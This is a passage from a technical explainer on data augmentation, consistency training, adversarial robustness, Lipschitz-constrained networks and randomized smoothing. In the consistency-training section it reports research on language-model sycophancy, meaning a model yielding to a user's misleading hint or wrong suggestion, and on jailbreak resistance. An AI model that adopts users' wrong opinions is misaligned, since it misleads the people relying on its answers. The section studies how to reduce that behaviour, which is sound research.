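$\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\delta_i$ for the change to example $i$. For each example, the program calculates which small change to the input would raise the loss fastest, makes it, and usually repeats this several times, staying within $r$ of the original. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered example, which keeps its original label.

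The inner search in adversarial training may miss the worst change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that when it does, training minimises a number lower than the true worst-case loss. The resulting model may be much harder to fool, but adversarial training does not guarantee this, and developers can only test the model against the attacks they know.

Data augmentation is also harder for language models, because words don't change by small amounts. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution by Fu and Barez from the same year. Their method searches for a change to the model's internal representation of a request that makes the response worse, then trains the model to respond well despite it. The change is limited so that it acts like a paraphrase. This training raised the model's win rate under the least favourable wording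 by about 0.5% to 4%.

### Examples from a generative model

A developer can also have another model generate new examples instead of altering existing ones by a fixed rule. For images, researchers have trained generators that take a picture and produce a different one of the same class. An example's neighbourhood is then whatever the generator produces, and nothing ensures that the new examples are labelled correctly, so some methods check the labels.

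Song, Razdan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Generalization Patterns*, used this approach to improve Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model. They first trained it on up to 1,000 examples of a task and collected 50 of its mistakes on separate validation questions. A much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, suggested a cause for each mistake, and the system grouped similar causes. For each group, the large model wrote a strategy and used it to generate variations on the training examples. It also wrote examples aimed at mistakes the small model made on its training data. Claude 3.5 Haiku graded the results from 1 to 10 and sent back batches that scored below 7. The small model then trained again, with half as many generated examples as original ones. It never trained on the validation questions themselves.

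| Task (1,000 original examples) | Original data only | With generated examples |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC Challenge) | 52.6% | 54.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 28.3% | 30.3% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 24.2% | 51.2% |
| Questions about a text (SQuAD) | 60.4% | 63.6% |

Song and colleagues report an average relative gain of 32%, but most of it comes from HellaSwag, where the original model did no better than guessing among four options. With about 500 test questions per task, gains of two or three points could be due to chance. Targeting the model's mistakes seems to have mattered. With an older method that only rephrases training examples, the model scored 45.2% on HellaSwag and became slightly worse at mathematics. In a separate test, leaving out the analysis of validation mistakes lowered the HellaSwag score by 3.8 points.

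Unlike crops and flips, generated examples can contain information that was not in the original sample. Here, that information came from a model with about 70 times as many weights. Part of the benefit therefore comes from learning from a stronger model, as it did in the earlier experiments when a single model learned from text an ensemble had written.

### Training language models to answer consistently

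Rewording a question often changes a language model's answer, even when the correct answer stays the same. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave two or more different answers to an average of 15% to 30% of multiple-choice questions when the wording varied. Consistency training treats rewordings as label-preserving changes and trains the model to respond to all of them the same way. It doesn't require known correct answers, because the model's own responses serve as the labels.

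Hejabi and colleagues applied this to 11 collections of language tasks, with 4 to 15 phrasings of each question. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, in three steps:

1. The model answers a question in every phrasing. If more than half of the answers agree, that answer becomes the label, and otherwise training skips the question.
2. Training raises the probability of the majority answer under every phrasing.
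3. An additional loss term pulls the probabilities for hesitant or dissenting phrasings towards those for the phrasings that gave the majority answer most confidently.

The probability that two phrasings of a question would get the same answer rose from 66.9% to 78.5% on average. The mean F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 47.5 to 56.5. Results were similar for Llama 3.2 3B. On four of the collections, the model also improved on phrasings held back from training, generally more so when it had trained on more of the other phrasings. When the researchers trained on one collection and tested on a different one, F1 rose in 74 of 80 cases.

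This method takes the model's most common answer across phrasings and trains it to give that answer to each one. Like any vote by a single model, it can't correct a wrong answer that most phrasings produce. On three of the collections, where the majority answer was often wrong, training made Qwen more consistent but no more accurate. An earlier method, which pulled the model's output for each phrasing towards the average output instead of the majority answer, slightly lowered agreement and raised F1 by only 1.4 points.

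Developers use a related method against sycophancy, the tendency of language models to adopt a user's stated opinion. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) introduced it. The model first answers a plain question $x$. Training then teaches it to give the same answer $y$ to a version $x'$ that includes a misleading hint, such as "I like answer A", by minimising

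$$-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x'),\qquad y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x),$$

where $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the model before this training and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. In the 2024 experiments, training against one kind of bias also reduced eight others.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried the method on Google's models. Gemma 3 27B resisted a user's wrong suggestion 67.8% of the time before training and 79.5% after. Its accuracy on the same questions without suggestions rose slightly, from 81.4% to 82.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's resistance improved from 86.0% to 89.2%, while its accuracy without suggestions fell from 90.3% to 89.1%. Using the model's own answers was important. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, its accuracy without suggestions dropped to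 66.4% and it became easier to mislead.

A second version of the method makes the model's internal activity match instead of its answers, and it reduced sycophancy about as well as the first. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared both versions and two more on the same data. With Gemma 2 2B, two of the four removed at least three quarters of the errors caused by the kind of hint used in training, and the other two removed about half. However, correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

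## What data augmentation leaves uncovered

A model trained on altered copies can still fail on changes missing from its training data. It can also learn wrong answers if an alteration changes the correct answer but the copy keeps the old label. Covering more changes takes more data, and the examples developers generate introduce errors.

### Corruptions missing from the training data

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained image classifiers on damaged photographs and tested them on other kinds of damage. Networks trained on one kind of damage, such as blur or low contrast, became much better than people at recognising pictures with that damage. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than guessing on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel.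 With 16 classes to choose from, guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look similar to people.

Training on more kinds of alteration did not solve the problem. Two further networks each learned to handle eight kinds at once, but their training left out one of the two noises. They scored 11% to 14% on the missing noise, while a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

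Training does transfer between corruptions that are similar enough. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured similarity by the effect of an alteration on a trained network's internal representation of a picture, which is a list of numbers. Let $f(t)$ be the average change that alteration $t$ causes in that list. The distance between a corruption $c$, which varies at random from picture to picture, and a set $A$ of training alterations is then

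$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-E_c[f(c)]\big\| .$$

Researchers trained CIFAR-10 networks with 512 different combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, networks had lower error when the corruption was closer to the nearest training alteration (rank correlation above 0.6). The distance is measured to the nearest alteration instead of the average one because a network needs only a few relevant examples. When networks were trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, their error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero.

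Training images can resemble a test corruption in ways that are easy to overlook. Laying shifted copies of a picture over each other produces something like motion blur, so training on the result protects against motion blur even if the developer has kept blur out of the training data. A good score on a standard set of corruptions may therefore come from such a resemblance. To check this, Mintun and colleagues made ten new corruptions that were unlike those in ImageNet-C, the usual test, but about equally hard for a network trained with ordinary augmentation.

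| Augmentation | Error on the usual corruptions | Error on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patches of random noise (Patch Gaussian) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| Mixtures of simple alterations (AugMix) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment together | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Augmenting with patches of noise lowered the error by 8.8 points on the usual corruptions but by only 1.1 on the new ones. The broadest method in the table kept more than half of its advantage on the new corruptions, but the benefit was uneven. It lowered the error on the inverse sparkles corruption only from 76.7% to 74.3%. Five other models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop in performance, which suggests that the new corruptions were not simply harder.

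The web images used to train models already include most of the usual corruptions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) report in *LAION-C* that they easily found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures in LAION, a large public collection of web images. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, does well on sketches and other artistic renderings, and *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) attributes much of that success to such renderings in CLIP's training data.

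Li and colleagues designed six distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. A large model recognised 99.8% of undistorted pictures, but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the pictures with stickers. After further training on pictures distorted in the same ways, it recognised 80.6% of the mosaics and 67.4% of the pictures with stickers.

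These scores are low partly because the researchers made the strongest distortions hard enough to reduce either people or a standard model to guessing. The best models, all from 2024 or earlier, matched or beat the best of 19 people on most distortions. In 2018, people did better than networks on nearly every kind of damage. Broader training has therefore reduced models' weakness to corruptions beyond those in the training data. Training on one more corruption teaches a model to handle that corruption and others like it. Developers can't measure the weakness that remains, though, because they can only test corruptions that somebody has thought of.

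### Alterations that change the right answer

Cropping photographs at random raises a classifier's average accuracy but can lower its accuracy on particular classes. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with crops of different sizes, repeating each experiment 20 times. As they reduced the smallest permitted crop from the whole picture to 8% of it, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

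They also prove a simple result about why this happens. Let $f^*(x)$ be the right answer for picture $x$, and let $T(x)$ be an altered copy that keeps the old label $y$. If the alteration changes the right answer, then $f^*(T(x))\neq y$. A network that fits its training data perfectly outputs $y$ for $T(x)$, so it is wrong there. Making more copies the same way can't correct this error, because each one repeats the wrong label.

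The harm is more common in some networks than in others. In a statistical test at the 99% confidence level, Balestriero and colleagues found that cropping had failed to raise ResNet-50's accuracy on 2.6% of classes. The figure was 0.7% for a vision transformer and zero for ConvNeXt, both newer designs, and chance alone could produce up to 1%. Weight decay, which doesn't alter the pictures, can cause the same problem. In the same test, it failed to raise ResNet-50's accuracy on 15.3% of classes.

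Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) showed in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* that much of the apparent harm comes from ImageNet's labels. When they regraded the networks with labels that accept any object in the picture, the average loss in accuracy on the 50 classes that cropping had hurt most shrank from 5 percentage points to 1. For barn spiders, the strongest cropping now gave the best accuracy. ImageNet also has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and changing the crop size mostly changes which of the two names a network gives.

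But some of the harm is real. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, but its training label is still "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. About a tenth of the confusions that Kirichenko and colleagues examined were between unrelated things, such as bath towels and pillows.

Leaving the harmed classes uncropped did not help when Balestriero and colleagues tried it, and in a later comparison it lowered accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes from 53.9% to 43.0%. This is probably because, as in the wheel example, the wrong labels come from crops of cars, so leaving pictures of wheels uncropped does not prevent them. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used gentler crops for 50 classes, such as "car", that the network had begun to predict too often. This raised accuracy on the affected classes to 56.3% and lowered average accuracy over all classes by only 0.1 points. Gentler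 cropping for every class would have raised accuracy on the affected classes to 59.1% but lowered the average by 2.1 points.

The targeted policy recovered nearly half of the loss with little downside. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that another method also reduced the differences between classes on five datasets. Augmentation could in principle remove this failure completely by discarding or relabelling every copy whose correct label has changed, but a program would already have to be a very good classifier to recognise all of those copies.

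### The cost of covering every small change

A developer might try to protect a model against small changes by training it on so many altered copies that every possible change is close to one of them. In high dimensions, this is impossible. Suppose the changes of interest are all those within distance $r$ of a picture, and "close" means within $r/10$. The volume of a ball of radius $r$ in $n$ dimensions is $c_n r^n$, where $c_n$ depends only on $n$. If $N$ balls of radius $r/10$ cover the large ball, their total volume must be at least as great:

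$$N\,c_n\Big(\frac{r}{10}\Big)^n\ge c_n r^n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\ge 10^n .$$

In three dimensions, that is at least 1,000 copies. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, so covering the changes to one picture would take at least $10^{3072}$ copies. Choosing the copies more cleverly can't lower this minimum, because the argument holds wherever they are placed.

A model does not need an example close to every input. A linear model with small weights changes slowly everywhere, even if it has seen only a few examples, and adversarial training searches for damaging changes instead of trying to sample all of them. The covering argument shows only that examples alone can't rule out errors, because without some limit on how sharply its output can change, a model could be right on every copy and wrong somewhere between them. Real photographs fill very little of the space of possible pictures,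 but that doesn't help much against an attacker, who can change the pixels in any direction.

Only experiments can show how much data adversarial training needs in practice. In an October 2026 review of results on CIFAR-10, Brau and colleagues reported that the network that best withstood known attacks had trained on 300 million generated pictures, 5,000 times as many as the dataset contains. It classified 74% of pictures correctly under attack, whereas ordinary networks, such as those in the mixup experiments, had exceeded 95% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures by 2017.

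Training that network took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a curve to such results that levels off at about 90%, which would take around $10^{30}$ operations to reach, roughly a billion times as many. If this curve holds, most of the remaining improvement would require an impractical amount of computation. But such a long extrapolation is very uncertain, and a better training method could follow a different curve.

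More training data also brings diminishing returns when developers want a proof that small changes to a picture can't alter the model's answer. Certified robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly with such a proof, for changes up to a chosen size. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training data added about five percentage points. At that rate, gaining ten points takes four times as much data, and gaining 30 takes 64 times as much. Training on generated pictures has raised certified accuracy by up to eight points in some experiments.

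Adding more training data also doesn't necessarily make a model more robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models with the same design but different training data. A larger collection without quality control brought little benefit, while a model trained on several high-quality datasets withstood common corruptions best. Better augmentation can therefore provide protection with fewer resources, but it can't replace a limit on how the model behaves between training examples.

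### Errors inherited from generated data

Generated pictures can look realistic and still make poor training data. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used 13 open image generators released between 2022 and 2025 to produce pictures of 200 ImageNet classes. They trained classifiers on each generator's pictures alone and tested them on real photographs. The newer generators followed instructions better, but when they received only the name of a class, their pictures tended to produce worse classifiers.

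The same thing happened with networks trained to locate objects. Networks trained on real photographs scored 20.2 on a standard measure of precision. Those trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, scored 11.9, and those trained on pictures from Qwen-Image, released in 2025, scored 3.1.

Classifiers trained on real photographs recognised the generated pictures fairly well, but the pictures were too similar to one another. Newer generators tended to produce a narrow range of attractive pictures that left out much of the variety in real ones. Detailed captions that a language model wrote from real photographs made the pictures more varied and improved the shapes in them, but did little for texture and fine detail.

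Some of that detail is lost before a generator creates anything new. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the component that three of the generators use to compress and restore images, then trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy on real photographs fell from 73.0% to about 70%. For classifiers given only the fine detail in each picture, it fell from 51.6% to between 37% and 38%.

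Adding generated data to real data can still help, as the CIFAR-10 results above and the language-model experiments by Song and colleagues show. But the new data will lack whatever the generator fails to produce.

The errors can grow if each generator learns from the output of the one before, an effect called model collapse. Suppose 1 in 1,000 real pictures is of a certain kind, and each model trains on a sample of 1,000 pictures and generates that kind exactly as often as it appeared in the sample. The first model's sample has a 37% chance of containing no pictures of that kind. If it contains none, the first model never generates one, and neither does any later model if each trains only on the previous model's output.

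More generally, the share in the first sample has variance $p(1-p)/n$. If each generation's output replaces the previous training data, the variance after $k$ generations is

$$p(1-p)\Big[1-\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^k\Big],$$

which at first grows almost in proportion to $k$. With $n=1{,}000$, it is about 49 times its original value after 50 generations. Eventually the share reaches either zero or one.

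Keeping the real data changes this result. If every new batch joins a growing pool that still includes the real sample, batch number $k$ makes up only $1/k$ of the pool. The random error it adds has a variance of at most $p(1-p)/(nk^2)$, and the total can never exceed

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\Big(1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots\Big)=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{n},$$

or about 1.64 times the variance from the real sample alone. Experiments with language models agree with both halves of this picture. Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on model output got worse. The same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the decline stopped when real data stayed in the pool.

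The calculation covers only errors due to chance. If every generator blurs the same textures, the pool fills with blurred pictures, and the real ones make up a shrinking share of it. Keeping real data prevents the worst of the collapse, but removing a generator's systematic errors requires a better generator or an independent check on its output.

### Practice on artificial mistakes

Developers can also add mistakes to the training data to teach a model to recover from them. For example, a driving system trained only on good driving gradually drifted onto the edge of its lane. Its developers fixed this by artificially shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the system to steer back.

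Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried the same idea on three small language models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. The models had to multiply four-digit numbers and solve small Sudoku puzzles, writing out each step. In a fifth of the training solutions, the researchers inserted one to four wrong steps. They followed each one with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step. Training rewarded the model for predicting the admission and the correction, but not the mistake.

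The models learned to catch inserted mistakes but often failed to detect or correct the ones that models make naturally. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained a second version of each model only on correct solutions, took wrong steps from its output, and had the first version continue from them. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5-Math detected 94% of inserted mistakes but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, it detected 78% of natural mistakes but corrected only 40%. It often flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

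The inserted mistakes were realistic. For 100 natural multiplication errors from each model, the researchers generated 10,000 artificial mistakes at the same step. These included the exact natural error at least 95% of the time, and 99% of the time for Gemma 3. Yet Gemma 3 detected 83% of inserted multiplication mistakes and only 20% of natural ones.

A likely reason is that an inserted mistake usually falls on a step the model would have got right, so it conflicts with the model's own calculation. A natural mistake falls on a step the model gets wrong, and the model tends to repeat the error when it checks that step. If so, augmentation has to cover the right kinds of mistake and also put them where the model itself would make them.

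The training helped two of the three models solve about 10 percentage points more Sudoku puzzles than their counterparts without it. The third did not improve, and the gains on multiplication were below 5 points. Larger models might learn more from artificial mistakes. Wu and colleagues tried having language models write more realistic ones, but these were often implausible or explicitly marked as wrong. Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch by training a model on its own attempts, but it requires a reliable way to check which attempts are right.

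## How continuity constraints work

A continuity constraint limits how fast a model's output can change as its input changes, so it restricts the model's behavior between training examples, which the examples alone can't control. If a developer knows that limit and the model's scores for a picture, they can use simple arithmetic to find a size below which no change to the picture can alter the answer, a proof that adversarial training doesn't provide.

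Most of this research measures changes by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. These values run from 0 to 1, though image files usually store them as levels from 0 to 255. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) write in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

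### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

The Lipschitz constant of a function $F$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|F(x')-F(x)\|\le L\,\|x'-x\|$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. For $F(x)=3x$ it is 3. The function $x^2$ has none, because its slope grows without limit. A classifier's final answer jumps from one class to another, so the constraint applies to the scores behind the answer.

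The simplest case is a classifier that computes a single score $F(x)$ for a picture $x$ and answers "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. If the score is 0.5 and $L=1$, the picture has to change by a distance of at least 0.5 before the score can reach zero. In general, the certified radius is $|F(x)|/L$.

With more classes, $F(x)$ is a list of scores. Let $A$ be the class with the highest score and $B$ any other class. The margin $M$ is the gap between the highest score and the second highest, so $F_A(x)-F_B(x)\ge M$. Changing the input by $\delta$ changes the scores by some vector $v$, whose length is at most $L\|\delta\|$. The gap between $A$ and $B$ changes by $v_A-v_B$, and since $(v_A-v_B)^2\le 2(v_A^2+v_B^2)$,

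$$|v_A-v_B|\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\|v\|\;\le\;\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\| .$$

Class $A$ therefore keeps the highest score as long as $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$ is less than $M$, which gives the certified radius

$$r=\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proved this formula in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), but for the certificates in their experiments they used a related bound that treats the network's last layer separately. With a margin of 0.5 and $L=1$, the radius is 0.35. The smallest change that closes a gap of 0.5 lowers the top score by 0.25 and raises the second by 0.25. This moves the list of scores a distance of $\sqrt{0.25^2+0.25^2}=0.35$, and with $L=1$ the input has to move at least as far. Once $L$ is known, calculating the radius for a new picture takes a single run of the network. The radius is a lower bound, so the answer may survive larger changes.

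A smaller $L$ doesn't by itself make the radius larger. Dividing every score by 10 divides $L$ by 10, but it also divides the margin by 10, so the radius is still $0.05/(\sqrt2\times0.1)\approx0.35$. The classes also stay in the same order, so the classifier gives the same answers. Researchers therefore usually fix $L$ at 1 and try to enlarge the margin.

The scale of the scores does matter during training, because the usual loss depends on the absolute size of the gaps. With two classes, a gap of 0.34 corresponds to a probability of 58% for the right class, so the loss still rewards widening the gap on a picture that the network already classifies correctly. If the loss first multiplies the scores by 32, the probability exceeds 99.99%. That picture then has little effect on training, which concentrates on the network's mistakes. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) points out that changing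 this multiplier is equivalent to changing $L$, and reports that the multiplier controls the generalization gap in networks with $L=1$. In experiments for *LiST* (2026), a network limited to $L=1$ was much less accurate than one limited to $L=32$.

### A bound for the whole network

Nobody can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network in a reasonable time, but an upper bound is easy to get from its layers. If the first layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 2 and the second by at most 3, the two together stretch them by at most 6. For a network of $K$ layers,

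$$L\;\le\;L_1\times L_2\times\cdots\times L_K .$$

The Lipschitz constants of most layers are easy to bound. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ of weights and adds a fixed vector, which cancels when one output is subtracted from another. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector, called the spectral norm of $W$. Between linear layers, most networks apply the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Some networks also add a layer's input to its output, which raises the bound from $L_k$ to $1+L_k$.

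The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave every distance unchanged, so the true constant is 1. A certificate based on the bound would be a quarter of the size it could be. In a small network trained in the ordinary way, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the product bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. The excess grows with depth. Fifty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of more than 600 million.

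Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. They rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so no layer stretches a direction that another layer shrinks. ReLU still loses some of the signal because it turns every negative number into zero. Many constrained networks therefore use functions that pass small changes on at full size, such as the absolute value or sorting numbers in pairs.

Attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate the words of a text to each other, does not fit this scheme. It multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its rate of change has no upper limit when inputs can be arbitrarily large. Researchers have designed replacements whose rate of change has a limit. But in October 2026 Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer, the kind of network built on attention, with certified radii comparable to those of image networks without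 attention.

### Three ways to enforce the bound

The oldest of the three methods adds a penalty to the loss. In 2017, Cisse and colleagues used

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^{\top}W-I\|_F^2$$

for each weight matrix, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero only when $W^{\top}W=I$, which is the definition of an orthogonal matrix. For a matrix with a single entry $w$, this entry has to be 1 or −1. With a suitable step size, training on the penalty alone would take $w$ from 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps. In practice, each update for the classification loss pulls the weights away again, and there is time for only a few corrective steps in between. The matrices end up close to orthogonal, but the penalty doesn't guarantee any particular $L$, so a developer who wants certificates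 has to calculate a bound from the final weights.

A penalty is easy to add to an existing training program, but it can reduce accuracy. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports tests of a Lipschitz penalty on small image classifiers. For a classifier with an ordinary linear output layer, the penalty raised accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits from 98.2% to 98.4%. It lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 76.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.2% to 65.2% on a small subset of ImageNet.

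Another method builds the constraint into the weights. Training adjusts a free matrix $\theta$, and the network uses a matrix calculated from $\theta$ that always satisfies the bound. The simplest calculation divides $\theta$ by its spectral norm. If $\theta$ makes some vectors 4 times longer and leaves others unchanged, the divided matrix preserves the length of the vectors $\theta$ lengthened and shrinks the others to a quarter of their length. Ten such layers could shrink some input changes to about a millionth of their size, and a network that barely responds to its input can't produce large margins.

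Calculations that always give an orthogonal matrix avoid this shrinkage. One of them, the Cayley transform, starts with a matrix $A$ whose entries change sign when its rows and columns trade places. In two dimensions, $A$ contains only one free number $a$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-a\\a&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=(I-A)^{-1}(I+A).$$

For $a=0.5$ this gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

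a rotation by 53 degrees. Training can set $a$ to any value, and $W$ will still be a rotation. The drawback is that the program has to repeat this calculation for every layer throughout training. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, need more elaborate versions.

Developers sometimes constrain only part of a network. In *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header and its application to resolve semantically proximal classification*, Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026) replaced the output layer of a trained vision transformer with two new layers whose weights they divided by their spectral norms. This let them keep the rest of the network, but it limits only how much the scores can change when the network's internal representation changes. A small change in the pixels could still cause a large change in that representation,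 so the bound gives no certified radius for the picture.

The newest method changes the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. An ordinary update adds a small matrix to $W$, and the sum is generally no longer orthogonal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, first remove the part of the update that would change lengths, then multiply $W$ by a small rotation:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W\,e^{A},\qquad A^{\top}=-A .$$

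The exponential of such an $A$ is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices, so the weights stay orthogonal after each update. Calculating the exponential exactly would be slow, but the updates are small, so Hu and colleagues usually need only the first few terms of its series, $I+A+A^2/2$. For a rotation of 0.01 radians in two dimensions, this approximation changes lengths by about one part in a billion. To stop such errors from accumulating, they replace each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

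Brau and colleagues knew of no such update rule for convolutional layers, so LipNeXt doesn't use them. Its layers instead move a quarter of the features at each position in the picture by one step, some in each of the four directions, and then use an orthogonal matrix to mix all the features at that position. Moving numbers around doesn't change the length of the whole list, so $L$ stays at 1. Only the shifts carry information between positions in these layers, and removing them lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 85.0% to 62.2%.

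### Why training must also enlarge the margin

A network with $L=1$ may still have certified radii too small to be useful. If the two highest scores differ by only 0.01, the radius is 0.007, which is less than a change of two levels in a single pixel value. Training therefore has to enlarge the margin between those scores as well as limit $L$.

A large margin is of little use unless $L$ is small. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 picture and two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 gave the picture a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 in the most damaging direction reduced it to zero. The margin fell by an average of about 146 per unit of distance, so this network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 100. The other network had $L=1$ and a margin of only 0.34, a thirtieth as large, but that margin can't fall faster than 1.41 per unit of distance. This gives a certified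 radius of about 0.24, more than three times the distance that changed the first network's answer.

To enlarge the margin, Tsuzuku and colleagues add $\sqrt2\,L\,c$ to the score of every wrong class before calculating the training loss, where $c$ is the radius they want to certify. For $L=1$ and $c=36/255$, or about 0.14, they add about 0.2. A picture on which the correct class leads by only 0.05 then counts as a mistake, so training keeps adjusting the network to widen that lead.

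The handicap is proportional to $L$, so if $c$ is extremely large, the best solution is a network with $L=0$, which gives every picture the same scores. Even a moderate $c$ can make some answers more stable but others wrong. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, a 2022 network called AOL classified 71.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, against 85.0% for a LipNeXt network with 256 million weights. But at a radius of 108/255, or 0.42, AOL had the higher certified accuracy, 49.0% against 43.3%. The two networks differ in design as well as in their loss, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

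Later losses are designed to focus this effort where it is most useful. One adjusts the handicap for each picture so that the required lead applies mainly to the closest competing class. Another reduces the pressure on pictures whose margin is already large, so that training focuses on the rest.

### Voting on noisy copies

Randomized smoothing produces a certificate without constraining the network's layers. It takes any classifier $f$, adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer:

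$$g(x)=\text{the class } c \text{ that maximises } P\,[\,f(x+\varepsilon)=c\,].$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ is drawn independently for each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If two pictures are close together, the distributions of their noisy copies largely overlap, so the vote can't change much between them, even if $f$ itself changes its answer abruptly.

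Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives a noisy copy the most common answer, and $p_B$ the probability for the second most common. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote has the same winner everywhere within the radius

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. It is 1.28 for $p_A=0.9$ and −1.28 for $p_B=0.1$, so if $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is $0.25\times2.56=0.64$.

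The proof uses the classifier whose vote would shift fastest as the picture moves. With two classes, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement. If it gives class $A$ to 90% of the noisy copies, its boundary must be $1.28\sigma=0.64$ away from the picture. Moving the picture 0.3 towards the boundary reduces $A$'s share to 75%, and moving it 0.64 reduces it to half. No classifier that starts at 90% can lose votes for $A$ faster. The flat one changes its answer just beyond 0.64, so no larger radius can be proved from the vote shares alone.

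The same formula follows from a Lipschitz constant. If $p_c(x)$ is the probability of class $c$, the score $\Phi^{-1}(p_c(x))$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, whatever the original classifier is. The gap between two scores therefore changes by at most $2/\sigma$ per unit of distance, and dividing the gap by this rate gives the radius. In the example, dividing the gap of 2.56 by the rate of 4 again gives 0.64. The $\sqrt2$ in the earlier formula becomes 2 because this bound applies to each score separately, not to the whole list of scores.

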